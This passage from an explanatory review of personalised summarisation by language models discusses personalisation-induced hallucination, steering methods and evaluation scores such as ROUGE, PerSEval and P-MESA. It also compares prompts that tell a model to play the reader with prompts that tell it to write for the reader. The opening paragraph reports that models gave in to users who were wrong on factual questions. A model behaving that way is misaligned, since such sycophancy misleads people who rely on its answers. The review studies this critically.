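Personal information doesn't always make models more agreeable about facts. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users' age, education, personality and similar traits. The models became more emotionally supportive but also, when giving personal advice, more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. On factual questions, models gave in to users who were wrong because the users objected, and the descriptions had no systematic effect on this.

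These descriptions contained traits but no opinions, while Jain and colleagues' profiles came from real conversations. Both sets of results could be right if models respond mainly to what a user appears to think or want. A reader profile that lists someone's job and knowledge would then be less likely to cause sycophancy than one that records their opinions. None of these experiments tested that directly with summaries.

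### When chat history spoils a factual answer

A different group, Sun and colleagues, studied how a user's history affects factual answers in *When Personalization Misleads*. They define a personalisation-induced hallucination as an error that appears only when the model has information about the user:

answer(question) = correct, but answer(question, user history) ≠ correct

Suppose a user has been planning a holiday in Lisbon and asks where Prince Henry the Navigator was born. If a model correctly answers Porto without the chat history but answers Lisbon with it, the error is a personalisation-induced hallucination. The history may have biased the model's answer towards Lisbon. This isn't necessarily sycophancy, because the user never expressed a belief about the prince's birthplace.

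The researchers attribute the error to changes in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of processing. Adding the user's history changes the hidden state from h to h′, and the difference, v = h′ − h, is the shift due to personalisation. If this shift partly overlaps with the direction in which the model represents facts, it can push the model away from the right answer.

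To test this, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions with and without a user's history, then compared the average final-layer hidden states of each pair of answers. The states were less similar when the history had led to a wrong answer than when the answer was still right. But they averaged over the words of the answers, and a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so we would expect the same result even if the explanation were wrong.

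Their test, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half can be answered only from the user's history, and half are factual questions that typically require combining two or more facts. For the factual half, the researchers chose questions that closely resembled each user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. They wanted the most confusing cases, although they don't describe selecting questions that the models had already got wrong. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

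The researchers tried three small models with four ways of supplying the history, and the models answered between 9% and 40% of the factual questions correctly. These scores are hard to interpret because the main results don't include the same models without any history. The prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, neither of which contained the answers. A model that followed this instruction would do badly even if personalisation had no effect on its grasp of facts. But accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the history, which supports their view that the history itself does harm.

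The researchers' experiment with simulated learners, who scored 10.5% lower with personalised teachers, has a similar flaw. Each learner started with questions it couldn't answer and kept asking until it said it understood. But the researchers told the ordinary teacher to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while they told the personalised teacher to answer concisely from the chat history. The ordinary teacher's better instructions could explain some or all of the difference in scores. No people took part, so the result is weak evidence of what human learners would remember.

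### Steering the model back to the facts

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prevent these errors, called factuality-preserving personalised steering. It changes the hidden states while the model is answering and doesn't retrain the model. It has three steps:

1. Find the layer where the history has the most influence. The researchers measure perplexity, which is low when a model finds the correct answer likely, with and without the history. For each layer they calculate |P(with) − P(without)| ÷ P(with), and they choose a layer where this difference is consistently large.
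2. Estimate the risk. A simple classifier reads the hidden state at that layer and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. It has learned from examples in which the history spoiled a factual answer and examples in which the model needed the history. A high p means that the history is probably doing harm.
3. Adjust the hidden state. Hard steering subtracts the whole shift v if p reaches a threshold, so the model continues as if it had never seen the history. Soft steering adds γ(p − 0.5)s, where γ sets the strength and s points from the average state for personal questions to the average state for factual ones. Mixed steering uses the soft method below the threshold and the hard method above it.

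For Llama, the researchers set γ to 3 and the threshold for mixed steering to 0.5. When a question has p = 0.3, the steering is 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.6 times s, which makes the model rely more on the history. When p = 0.8, the steering completely removes the effect of the history.

This table gives Llama's accuracy when it received relevant extracts from the user's history.

| Steering | Personal questions | Factual questions |
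|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

Hard steering recovered the facts but made the model worse at personal questions. Mixed steering was nearly as accurate on facts and kept almost all the benefit of the history. Results were broadly similar for the other models and ways of supplying the history. In the simulated lessons, mixed steering raised the learners' scores by an average of 7.0%.

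Most of the improvement came from ignoring the history when the question didn't need it. Replacing the classifier's output with random guesses lowered Llama's average over both kinds of question from 57.6% to 31.0%. The classifier's task was fairly easy, though, because every test question either required the history or was unrelated to it, and the training examples came from the same two groups. An operator might get much of the same benefit by deciding for each question whether to include the history in the prompt. That would also work with commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders can't change.

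A gentler option is to organise the facts stored about the user. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted them by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best format reduced the influence of facts from unrelated areas by an average of 8.8% without making the answers less useful.

None of these remedies has an obvious equivalent for summaries. The models that Sun and colleagues steered were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they answered short questions without a source text. Answering a question about Prince Henry doesn't require the user's history, so removing it does no harm. But a model writing a tailored summary needs the reader profile in almost every sentence to decide which terms to explain and which results to put first, so removing the profile's influence would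 also remove the tailoring.

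## How is a tailored summary scored?

Comparing two ways of tailoring a summary requires scoring the results. Asking readers to score them is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software. For most of the history of automatic summarisation, the software compared each summary with a reference, an example of a good summary usually written by a person. This method works only if the same summary is right for every reader.

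### The trouble with a single reference

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, is the best-known score for comparing a summary with a reference summary. Its simplest version counts the words they share. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

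Suppose the reference for the invented drug trial contains the sentence "Dizziness made 6 in 100 people stop taking the drug". A summary with the words "6% quit treatment because of dizziness" shares only "6" and "dizziness" with it, so its recall is 2 words out of 10, or 20%. A summary with the sentence "Dizziness made 60 in 100 people stop taking the drug" gets 90% because only one word differs, even though the rate it gives is ten times too high.

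Newer scores such as BERTScore compare meanings instead of exact words, which helps with paraphrases. But a single reference summary still can't represent readers who need different things. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people reading about a war, one interested in civilian suffering and the other in the battles. A summary with everything either reader wants has perfect recall against both readers' ideal summaries, and one with only what both want has perfect precision, but neither summary suits either reader.

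The same happens with the drug trial. Suppose the nurse and the budget officer both need the results on falls and dizziness. The nurse also needs to know that the trial excluded people with kidney disease, and the budget officer needs to know that the drug's maker funded it. If we count facts instead of words, a summary with all four facts has an F1 of 86% for both readers. A summary with only falls and dizziness still gets 80%, although it doesn't tell the nurse about the kidney exclusion.

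ROUGE can also fall when other measures improve. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, had GPT-4o summarise meetings either directly or by first extracting and checking facts. On one set of meetings, the second method lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 37.7 to 22.9 out of 100, but an LLM judge's typical ratings for hallucinations and omissions both improved from 3 to 1, on a scale where 5 is worst. The judge could be mistaken, but the new summaries grouped points by theme, so they would have differed from the references even if they were better.

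### Do the versions differ as much as they should?

Yu and colleagues' Jaccard distance measured how much versions for different audiences differed, but not how much they should have. A score called EGISES, which Vansh and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the two. It requires several people to write their own ideal summaries of the same document. Dasgupta and colleagues give the formula for reader j as:

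responsiveness(j) = average over readers k of (min(X, Y) + ε) ÷ (max(X, Y) + ε)

EGISES = 1 − average responsiveness over all readers and documents

X is the distance between the ideal summaries of readers j and k, and Y is the distance between the summaries that the system wrote for them. Any distance between texts that runs from 0 to 1 will do, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full formula also weights the distances. If uⱼ and uₖ are the ideal summaries, d is the document and σ is the distance, then:

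X = σ(uⱼ, uₖ) × exp(wⱼₖ) ÷ Σₗ exp(wⱼₗ), where wⱼₖ = σ(uⱼ, uₖ) ÷ σ(uⱼ, d)

The weights exaggerate the larger differences. Y has the same form, with the system's summaries in place of the ideal ones.

Ignoring the weights, suppose the nurse's and the budget officer's ideal summaries are 0.5 apart. If the system's two summaries are only 0.1 apart, responsiveness is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and EGISES is 0.8, which is poor because lower is better. If the system's summaries are 0.5 apart, EGISES is 0, the best score. If they are 1.0 apart, EGISES rises to 0.5 because the system has changed the summary too much.

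Now suppose the system mixes up the two readers and gives each the other's ideal summary. The summaries are still 0.5 apart, so EGISES is still 0, a perfect score for responsiveness, even though both readers got the wrong summary. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, in general, a system's summaries can move away from what the readers wanted without any change in EGISES.

Their own score, PerSEval, therefore multiplies responsiveness by a penalty factor between 0 and 1:

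PerSEval(j) = responsiveness(j) × factor(j)

factor(j) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 10^α × exp(−10^β × (A + C)))

A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^γ × exp(−10 × b ÷ (1 − b)))

C = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^γ × exp(−10 × (e − b) ÷ (m − b)))

Here e is the distance between reader j's summary and the one that reader wanted. Among all the readers of the document, b is the smallest such distance and m is the average. A is large when even the best summary is far from what its reader wanted, and C is large when reader j's summary is much worse than the best one. The recommended settings are α = 3, β = 1.7 and γ = 4. The score can't exceed the responsiveness, and inaccuracy can lower it. In the mix-up, both summaries are 0.5 from what their readers wanted, which makes A about 0.69 and the factor almost zero.

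With these settings, the penalty is very harsh. Suppose the nurse's summary is 0.10 from the ideal and the budget officer's is 0.12. Both are close, but (e − b) ÷ (m − b) for the budget officer is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, so C is almost 1 and the factor is again practically zero. With two readers, the slightly worse summary always gets almost no credit. In larger groups, so does any summary that is no closer to the ideal than average. A low PerSEval score may therefore mean only that a system served some readers slightly better than others.

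The evidence that PerSEval matches human judgment is also indirect. Dasgupta and colleagues scored ten systems on news articles for which readers had written their own headlines, about four per article. Then 169 graduate students rated how similar pairs of headlines were. The researchers used these ratings to build a human version of the score, which correlated with PerSEval at 0.73 across the ten systems. But the students never judged whether a headline suited them, and the penalty in the "human" score came from automatic measures such as ROUGE. So the result mostly shows that people and software can agree on how much two headlines differ.

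Researchers have used both scores to compare systems. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested 17 language models with EGISES in *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?* Fifteen of the models did 1.6% to 3.6% worse when the prompt contained richer information about readers. Because EGISES ignores accuracy, this doesn't show that readers would have liked the summaries less. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) uses PerSEval to check whether extra training data helps. A nurse can't use either score to judge a single summary, because both require an ideal summary from each of several readers.

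### A judge with a reader profile

Kirstein and colleagues designed P-MESA to score one summary for one reader without a reference summary. It uses GPT-4o as the judge, with the reader's profile in the prompt. The judge looks for possible errors, rates how serious each one is, and combines the ratings into a score for each of seven dimensions. Scores run from 0 for no error to 5 for the worst, so a relevance score of 4 means much of the summary is irrelevant.

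Kirstein and colleagues drew the dimensions from a review of research on personalisation. They collected 50 papers, kept 36 and found nine candidate dimensions. Three people then tried these out on 48 meeting summaries by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Half the prompts had asked the model to write for the reader, and half had asked it to take the reader's role. The researchers then dropped "personal preferences", which they could rarely apply because the data included little about readers' tastes. They also merged two dimensions about the reader's aims into goal alignment.

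To validate the judge, four people rated each of another 48 summaries, generated from different meetings. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs. Balanced accuracy averages how often the judge flagged an error when people had found one and how often it flagged none when they hadn't. For factuality, these were 92.8% and 90.6%, which average 91.7%. The rank correlation measures how similarly the judge and the people ranked errors by seriousness.

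| Dimension | What a good summary does | Balanced accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Agrees with the transcript | 91.7% | 0.76 |
| Completeness | Includes the critical information this reader needs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relevance | Leaves out what this reader doesn't need | 93.3% | 0.78 |
| Goal alignment | Addresses the reader's main aims | 92.7% | 0.81 |
| Priority structuring | Puts the most urgent points first | 90.2% | 0.73 |
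| Knowledge-level fit | Uses suitable vocabulary and detail | 90.0% | 0.70 |
| Contextual framing | Gives the background the reader needs | 89.1% | 0.79 |

The differences in balanced accuracy mean little with only 48 summaries. Knowledge-level fit had the lowest rank correlation and the lowest agreement beyond chance, at 0.62 compared with 0.74 or more for the other dimensions. People also agreed with each other least on this dimension. Whether "placebo" needs explaining to a nurse is partly a matter of opinion, so no judge could match every rater.

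The missing figures for completeness are a bigger gap. The published results instead cover personal preferences, the dimension the researchers had dropped. The completeness score should catch a missing kidney exclusion, but the validation doesn't show whether the judge would catch one.

The readers were also invented, and the raters, mostly students aged 22 to 29, read a profile and judged on that person's behalf. Their agreement with GPT-4o shows that a model and careful outsiders draw similar conclusions from the same description. An actual project manager might have wanted something neither considered. Kirstein and colleagues also used P-MESA to compare prompts that tell a model to write for a reader with prompts that tell it to play that reader, so P-MESA's limits apply to those results too.

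### Did the reader get the information they needed?

Cachola and colleagues tested scores against readers' own judgments. They define information satisfaction as how well a summary meets the need that brought the reader to the source, given the reader's query and profile. They designed two scores to measure this, using an LLM judge. The judge splits the summary into separate facts and decides which are relevant to the reader. It also uses the profile, query and source to list the facts the reader needs, then checks which of these the summary covers.

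persona precision = relevant facts in the summary ÷ all facts in the summary

persona recall = needed facts that the summary covers ÷ all needed facts

Suppose the judge decides that the nurse in the drug-trial example needs four facts: the result on falls, how many people stopped because of dizziness, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, and the participants' ages. Apart from its advice, the nurse's summary contains six facts: two figures for falls, two for dizziness, the kidney exclusion, and the ages. All six are relevant and together they cover the four needs, so precision and recall are both 100%.

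The budget officer's summary contains five facts: one fewer fall for every 20 people, 6% stopping because of dizziness, the size of the trial, the ages and the funding. If the nurse received this summary by mistake, and the judge considered the size and the funding irrelevant to the nurse, precision would be 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Recall would be 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, because the kidney exclusion is missing. Recall would also be 75% if the ages were missing instead, though that omission would usually be less dangerous. Cachola and colleagues acknowledge that a good score would have to weight facts by their importance to the reader.

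They tested these and many other scores by altering summaries in five ways. They took 50 documents from each of four collections of scientific papers and, for each summary:

1. added up to five sentences from other documents, which should lower the score;
2. rebuilt the summary one sentence at a time, which should raise it;
3. made the wording longer without adding information, which should leave it unchanged;
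4. made the wording shorter without removing information, which should also leave it unchanged;
5. rewrote the summary for a different audience, which should lower it.

The table gives the rank correlation between the amount of change and the score for four of the measures. The last three use Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. "Informativeness" is the judge's rating of how useful the summary is to the particular reader. A measure passed if its correlation was at least 0.4 in the expected direction on the tests where the score should change, and within 0.2 of zero on the others. A dash means the correlation is undefined, as when a score never changes.

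| Test | Expected | ROUGE-1 | Informativeness | Persona precision | Persona recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences | Fall | −1.00 | 0.85 | – | 0.20 |
| Rebuilding | Rise | −0.63 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Longer wording | No change | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Shorter wording | No change | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Different audience | Fall | −0.40 | 0.32 | – | 0.80 |

No score passed every test. Adding more unrelated sentences raised the informativeness score, so the judge apparently rewarded quantity rather than usefulness. Persona precision is meant to penalise irrelevant facts, but adding sentences from other papers did not lower it. With a smaller judge, Prometheus 7B, a largely different set of scores passed, which suggests that the results depend as much on the judge as on what it is told to measure.

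Some of the tests are less informative than they look. The length tests seem to have compared only two versions, and with two versions even a tiny difference gives a correlation of 1 or −1. Cachola and colleagues also counted how often a score stayed within 5% of its original value, and most scores failed that fairer test too. The audience test also relied on correlation, which requires an order, but its new readers were an undergraduate, a journalist and an expert, who have no natural order.

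ROUGE's result on the rebuilding test is also odd. If the reference was the complete summary, adding its sentences back should have raised the F1 score every time. Cachola and colleagues suggest that ROUGE gives short texts higher scores, but the problem may be how they averaged scores for summaries of different lengths.

Their experiment with people gives better evidence. Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, described their backgrounds and asked questions from their work. For each question, the system found ten abstracts of research papers. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.1 each summarised these twice, once with the volunteer's profile and once without. The volunteers compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament and could reject both in a pair. They made 420 comparisons across 140 questions.

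When volunteers picked a winner between a profile-based summary and an untailored one, they chose the profile-based one 58.5% of the time. Cachola and colleagues also report that profile-based summaries won 63.2% of the finals, but this includes finals between two profile-based summaries. After they adjusted for which model wrote each summary, the odds that a volunteer would prefer DeepSeek's profile-based summary to its untailored one were 1.86 to 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 3.42, so the preference could be substantial or close to zero.

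The choice of model mattered more than the profile. DeepSeek's summaries beat Llama's in 73% of their direct first-round matches. Cachola and colleagues suspect that Llama is worse at tailoring, but its untailored summaries also did badly. Their own estimates imply that when Llama wrote both summaries, the odds were about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the one written with the profile.

The automatic scores barely predicted what people chose. Cachola and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The traditional scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 and the LLM judges from −0.18 to 0.16. Persona precision and persona recall were between −0.15 and −0.09, slightly below chance.

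This was not a fair test of ROUGE, because the researchers had no reference summaries and used the titles of the retrieved papers instead. Both judges are also much weaker than the best current models, and one of them, Llama, was scoring its own summaries against another model's, which people preferred. A stronger judge might do better, but the experiment shows that putting a reader's profile in the prompt doesn't guarantee a useful score.

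### Can a model stand in for a reader?

LLM judges look far more reliable when outsiders decide the right answer. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students in computer science read a user's profile and picked the more personalised and useful of two responses. An LLM judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a judge and human raters preferred the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Those pairs were easy to judge, since the raters gave the better response an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse one 0.12. The raters also scored the responses against a list of what the user wanted, which a judge rarely has for a real reader.

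Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared models' choices with people's own answers. GPT-4 read a description of a person and two possible responses, and had to pick which one the person had actually given or preferred. It was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 95% on Reddit posts whose text revealed the personal details in question, 73% on preferences between chatbot answers, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to upsetting news stories.

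On 300 of the survey questions, the majority of three human judges matched the person's own answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. Dong and colleagues think the descriptions contained too little information, since knowing that someone is a doctor barely helps predict which drinks they like. If so, a more capable judge won't solve the problem. The profile "nurse in a falls clinic" doesn't show whether the nurse already knows about the kidney exclusion, so neither a model nor a colleague could tell whether repeating it would be useful.

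Some AI judges can indicate when their answers are less reliable. When GPT-4 rated its own certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right about 90% of the time on chatbot preferences and 80% on opinions. But it gave ratings that high in only 12% of the chatbot cases and 16% of the opinion cases. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 were no more accurate when they reported high certainty. None of these tasks involved choosing between summaries, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

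Some qualities of a summary are harder to judge than others, even without a particular reader in mind. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts who rated news summaries agreed well with each other on consistency with the source (0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha) but poorly on relevance (0.40). LLM judges also agreed with the experts most on consistency (up to 0.73), and their agreement on fluency was sometimes negative. Raters deciding what matters often have no right answer to find, whereas they usually do when checking a statement against the source.

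Predicting what readers prefer is also different from predicting what they will learn. Chan and colleagues found almost no relationship between how highly people rated a summary and how well they understood it. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, therefore measure learning directly, by asking the same questions before and after someone reads a text:

knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before reading

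If a patient answers two of six questions about the drug trial correctly before reading a summary and five afterwards, the gain is three questions out of six, or 50 percentage points. Each question includes an "I do not know" option, which separates people who have no answer from people who believe a wrong one. Soós and colleagues tested this method with 30 science and engineering students and 30 research topics. The students gained similar amounts from news articles and abstracts, with medians of about 60 and 50 points, and much less from posts on X.

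They then tried to replace the students with a language model. A model that simply answered the questions got too many right and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to answer as a particular kind of student changed little. Its answers became more realistic when it had to write down what a reader would remember and answer from those notes alone. The biggest improvement came from having it give a probability for each answer, including "I do not know", and then drawing one answer at random according to those probabilities.

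The adjusted simulation came close to the students' overall results for news and abstracts, though its simulated knowledge before reading was still too high. The researchers had tuned it on the same students' answers, which partly explains the match. In a second experiment with people, however, readers learned more from articles the simulation had helped select than from those from a strong baseline. Because the simulation represents a mixture of five types of student, it can help choose between articles for a group but can't predict what a particular patient will misunderstand.

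### Why fit and faithfulness need separate scores

A summary can score well for fit and still contain a factual error. Persona precision depends on whether a fact is relevant, and persona recall depends on whether the summary addresses a need. Neither involves checking facts against the source. Cachola and colleagues told their volunteers to judge whether a summary answered the query, not whether it was faithful. PerSEval penalises inaccuracy, but measures it as distance from the summary the reader wanted. If the reader's own version is misleading, a system scores higher for reproducing the mistake.

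Combining fit and faithfulness into one number makes such errors harder to see. Suppose the nurse's summary said that 60% of people stopped taking the drug because of dizziness, instead of 6%. Its persona recall would still be 100%, because it addresses all four needs, and its faithfulness would be 83%, because five of its six facts are right. The average is 92%. A second summary with no errors that leaves out the participants' ages would have 75% recall and 100% faithfulness, an average of 88%. The first summary scores higher, even though its error could lead the nurse to warn patients off the drug. With separate scores, a checker would know to correct a figure in the first and add a sentence to the second.

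## Should the model play the reader or write for the reader?

"Persona prompting" can mean telling a model to be the reader, telling it to be a certain kind of writer, or describing the reader and asking it to write for that person. These prompts may differ by only a few words, but the resulting summaries can differ in content and accuracy.

### Three instructions

Suppose a nurse in a falls clinic wants a summary of the invented drug trial. A role-play prompt could tell the model, "You are a nurse in a falls clinic. Write notes on this trial for yourself." The result might be:

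> I should check for kidney disease before the first dose and ask about dizziness at follow-up, since 6% stopped because of it, compared with 2% on placebo. Falls occurred in 15%, compared with 20% on placebo. Most of my patients are over 75, so I'm not sure this applies.

Notes like these can be brief because people rarely explain things to themselves. The last sentence is a profile hallucination, since the prompt didn't give the patients' ages. A model writing as a nurse can easily mention "my patients" and then have to make them up.

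A role-play prompt can instead give the model the role of a writer: "You are an experienced medical writer. Summarise this trial." This prompt doesn't mention the nurse, so it will probably produce a summary for everybody:

> In a one-year trial of 400 adults aged 40 to 65, 15% of those on the drug had a fall, compared with 20% of those on a placebo. Dizziness led 6% of the drug group and 2% of the placebo group to stop treatment. The drug's maker paid for the trial, which excluded people with kidney disease.

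An explicit tailoring prompt describes the reader: "Summarise this trial for a nurse who starts patients on the drug and sees them again a month later. The nurse knows what a placebo is." The model might write:

> The trial excluded people with kidney disease, so check for it before the first dose. At the one-month visit, ask about dizziness, which made 6% of people stop taking the drug, compared with 2% on placebo. Over a year, 15% of people on the drug had a fall, compared with 20% on placebo. Participants were 40 to 65.

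The choice of instruction could matter more when the reader knows little. A patient who has never heard of a placebo can't explain the word, so a model that imitated this patient perfectly wouldn't explain it either. A model writing for the patient can explain the word using knowledge that the patient lacks.

Many prompts, including those used by Joshi and colleagues and by Salvi and colleagues, give the model a writer's role and also describe the reader. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the role had any effect beyond that of the description.

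### How FRAME and SCOPE work

Kirstein and colleagues compared playing the reader with writing for the reader, using summaries of meetings. They also tested their own method, SCOPE, which has the model answer nine questions before it chooses what to include. They designed SCOPE to work with FRAME, a pipeline that uses separate prompts for each stage of summarising:

1. Extract the facts. The model lists facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it. For the drug trial, one fact might be that 6% of people stopped because of dizziness, and its context would be that they were taking the drug and that 2% stopped on placebo.
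2. Verify them. The model compares each fact with the transcript, removes unsupported claims and adds important information that is missing.
3. Rank them. The model scores each fact from 1 to 10 for relevance. Decisions usually get 9 or 10 and minor background gets 1 to 3. The model also merges facts that repeat each other.
4. Make an outline. Facts with a score of 8 or more become the main points, while those with 6 or 7 can supply context.
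5. Write the summary. The model turns the outline into prose using only the extracted facts. A further prompt looks for errors and can send the draft back for revision.

An average meeting produced 103 facts, of which the pipeline kept 41. The finished summary used about 9 as main points and 12 as context. FRAME took nearly four minutes and cost $0.21 per meeting, compared with five seconds and $0.06 for a single prompt.

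SCOPE filters the facts before the ranking stage. The prompt gives the model a reader profile and asks, in slightly different words:

1. What do you already know?
2. Which project are you working on?
3. What are your main interests and goals?
4. Which facts are most relevant to your role, and why?
5. Is anything urgent, given your responsibilities?
6. Which facts need simplifying or more context?
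7. Looking again at the facts you chose, what are concrete examples of why they matter to you?
8. Which facts are irrelevant to you, and why?
9. Which facts were hard to classify?

The model then rates its certainty about each fact it has selected, from 0 to 100, and keeps those above 40.

With an ordinary prompt, the model has to work out what the reader needs while writing. SCOPE makes it write down those needs first. In one example, GPT-4o answered as a graduate student who understood probabilistic models and wanted to predict people's behaviour more accurately. It then picked facts about how different clues affect a prediction. Kirstein and colleagues took the idea from psychology experiments in which people explain their reasoning aloud.

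### Better selection, worse accuracy

To compare the instructions without FRAME, Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4o write summaries from a single prompt. They told the model to write for the reader in one version of the prompt, told it to be the reader in another, and included the SCOPE questions in another. GPT-4o also scored the results with P-MESA, the set of seven ratings for tailored summaries.

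Five people then rated summaries for 20 pairings of a meeting with a reader profile. Each pairing had one summary from each of the three methods, in random order, and the raters also ranked the three summaries from best to worst.

This table gives the median ratings for explicit tailoring, then playing the reader, then SCOPE. Lower numbers are better.

| Dimension | GPT-4o's ratings | People's ratings |
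|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 / 4 / 2 | 2.5 / 3.5 / 2 |
| Completeness | 5 / 4 / 3 | 4.5 / 3 / 3 |
| Relevance | 3 / 3 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Goal alignment | 3 / 3 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 / 2 |
| Priority structuring | 4 / 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Knowledge-level fit | 2 / 2 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 3 / 1 |
| Contextual framing | 5 / 4 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 4 / 3 |
| Overall rank | – | 3 / 2 / 1 |

People thought playing the reader selected more suitable content than explicit tailoring did. They rated it a point higher on relevance and goal alignment and 1.5 points higher on completeness, but a point lower on factuality. GPT-4o's ratings were also higher for completeness and lower for factuality, but showed no difference in relevance or goal alignment, so the evidence for better selection is less consistent.

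The raters still ranked the role-play summaries above the explicitly tailored ones. A company that chose between the prompts by asking people which summaries they preferred would probably pick the one that produces less accurate summaries.

People and GPT-4o both rated SCOPE best or tied for best on every dimension. Its lead among the human raters may be partly due to FRAME, because Kirstein and colleagues don't specify whether the SCOPE summaries those raters scored came from that pipeline or from a single prompt.

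The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain. People's factuality ratings varied widely within each method (standard deviations were about 1.4 for explicit tailoring and 1.6 for role-play). Kirstein and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences and don't give the number of summaries behind GPT-4o's ratings. In another of their tests, GPT-4o's single-prompt role-play summaries had a median factuality rating of 3 instead of 4, which would halve the gap with explicit tailoring.

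In one set of examples, the reader, "Grad A", had attended a meeting about a program that models decisions as a network of probabilities. The explicitly tailored summary repeated Grad A's own comments, despite an instruction to emphasize other people's contributions. The role-play summary mostly reported what a professor had said, including a warning to avoid loops in the network.

SCOPE's summary omitted that warning but repeatedly described the discussion as a good match for Grad A's interests. Its last sentence mentioned the meeting's "valuable insights" without reporting a single decision. Kirstein and colleagues consider these references to the reader a strength, but telling a nurse that a trial is relevant to nurses adds words and no information. It may also raise the ratings, because someone checking a summary against a profile could mistake a claim of relevance for relevant content.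 This is only one example, so we can't tell how often it happened.

### Was it the role or the rest of the prompt?

The prompts differed in more than the model's role. The explicit tailoring prompt was short and gave the model a writer's role, "an expert summarization agent". The role-play prompt had longer instructions, which were to write notes that the reader might write for personal use, leave out anything the reader already knew, and emphasize what was new and useful. These instructions could explain the better selection even if playing the reader had no effect.

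An explicit tailoring prompt could include the same instructions without asking the model to play the nurse. For the drug trial, it could ask the model to leave out what the nurse already knows and begin with anything the nurse has to do.

The role-play prompt's lower accuracy is harder to explain, since both prompts told GPT-4o to use only information from the transcript. The role-play prompt also asked the model to consider the reader's values and attitude to risk and to provide suitable background. The model may have invented any of these details that the profile or transcript didn't contain. In Chan and colleagues' study, a first-person backstory lowered faithfulness more than a structured profile did, which fits this explanation, although their models always wrote as a science communicator.

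SCOPE also involves some role-play. Its questions refer to the model as "you", and the version for FRAME includes an instruction to "embody" the reader. SCOPE's better results therefore suggest that a model playing the reader does better if it first works out what that reader needs, not that playing the reader is a mistake.

Some of SCOPE's questions could encourage profile hallucination. If a profile identifies the reader only as a nurse, a model can't answer "Which project are you currently working on?" without making something up. Kirstein and colleagues report that SCOPE reduced profile hallucination, but they base this on examples and don't count the cases. A safer version might ask what information the profile contains about the reader's work, and allow "nothing" as an answer. Comparing that version with the original would also show whether SCOPE needs the model to play the reader.

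### What the pipeline contributed

Kirstein and colleagues also tested role-play and SCOPE inside FRAME. The table gives GPT-4o's median ratings for recorded meetings, then for simulated ones. The last row comes from a separate rating of hallucinations, where lower is again better.

| Dimension | Role-play, single prompt | Role-play in FRAME | SCOPE in FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
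| Completeness | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Relevance | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Goal alignment | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Priority structuring | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| Knowledge-level fit | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Contextual framing | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Hallucination | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

Kirstein and colleagues write that adding SCOPE improved all seven P-MESA dimensions, but their medians don't support this. For recorded meetings, SCOPE improved one dimension, worsened another and left five unchanged. For simulated meetings, it improved four and left three unchanged.

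The pipeline seems to matter more than the wording for factuality and completeness. Moving the role-play prompt into FRAME improved both ratings, and then replacing role-play with SCOPE changed neither. The pipeline and SCOPE each improved the hallucination rating by a point. A team that wants accurate tailored summaries may therefore gain more by extracting and checking the facts first than by rewording the prompt.

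It's less clear which parts of the pipeline are responsible. In a test without reader profiles, removing the verification stage didn't change the median ratings. Merging fact extraction with ranking raised the hallucination rating from 1 to 5. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that a model can't reliably find facts and judge their relevance at the same time. But merging all the stages into one prompt raised the hallucination rating only to 2, which doesn't fit that explanation. The omission rating was more consistent, rising from 1 to 4 in every merged version.

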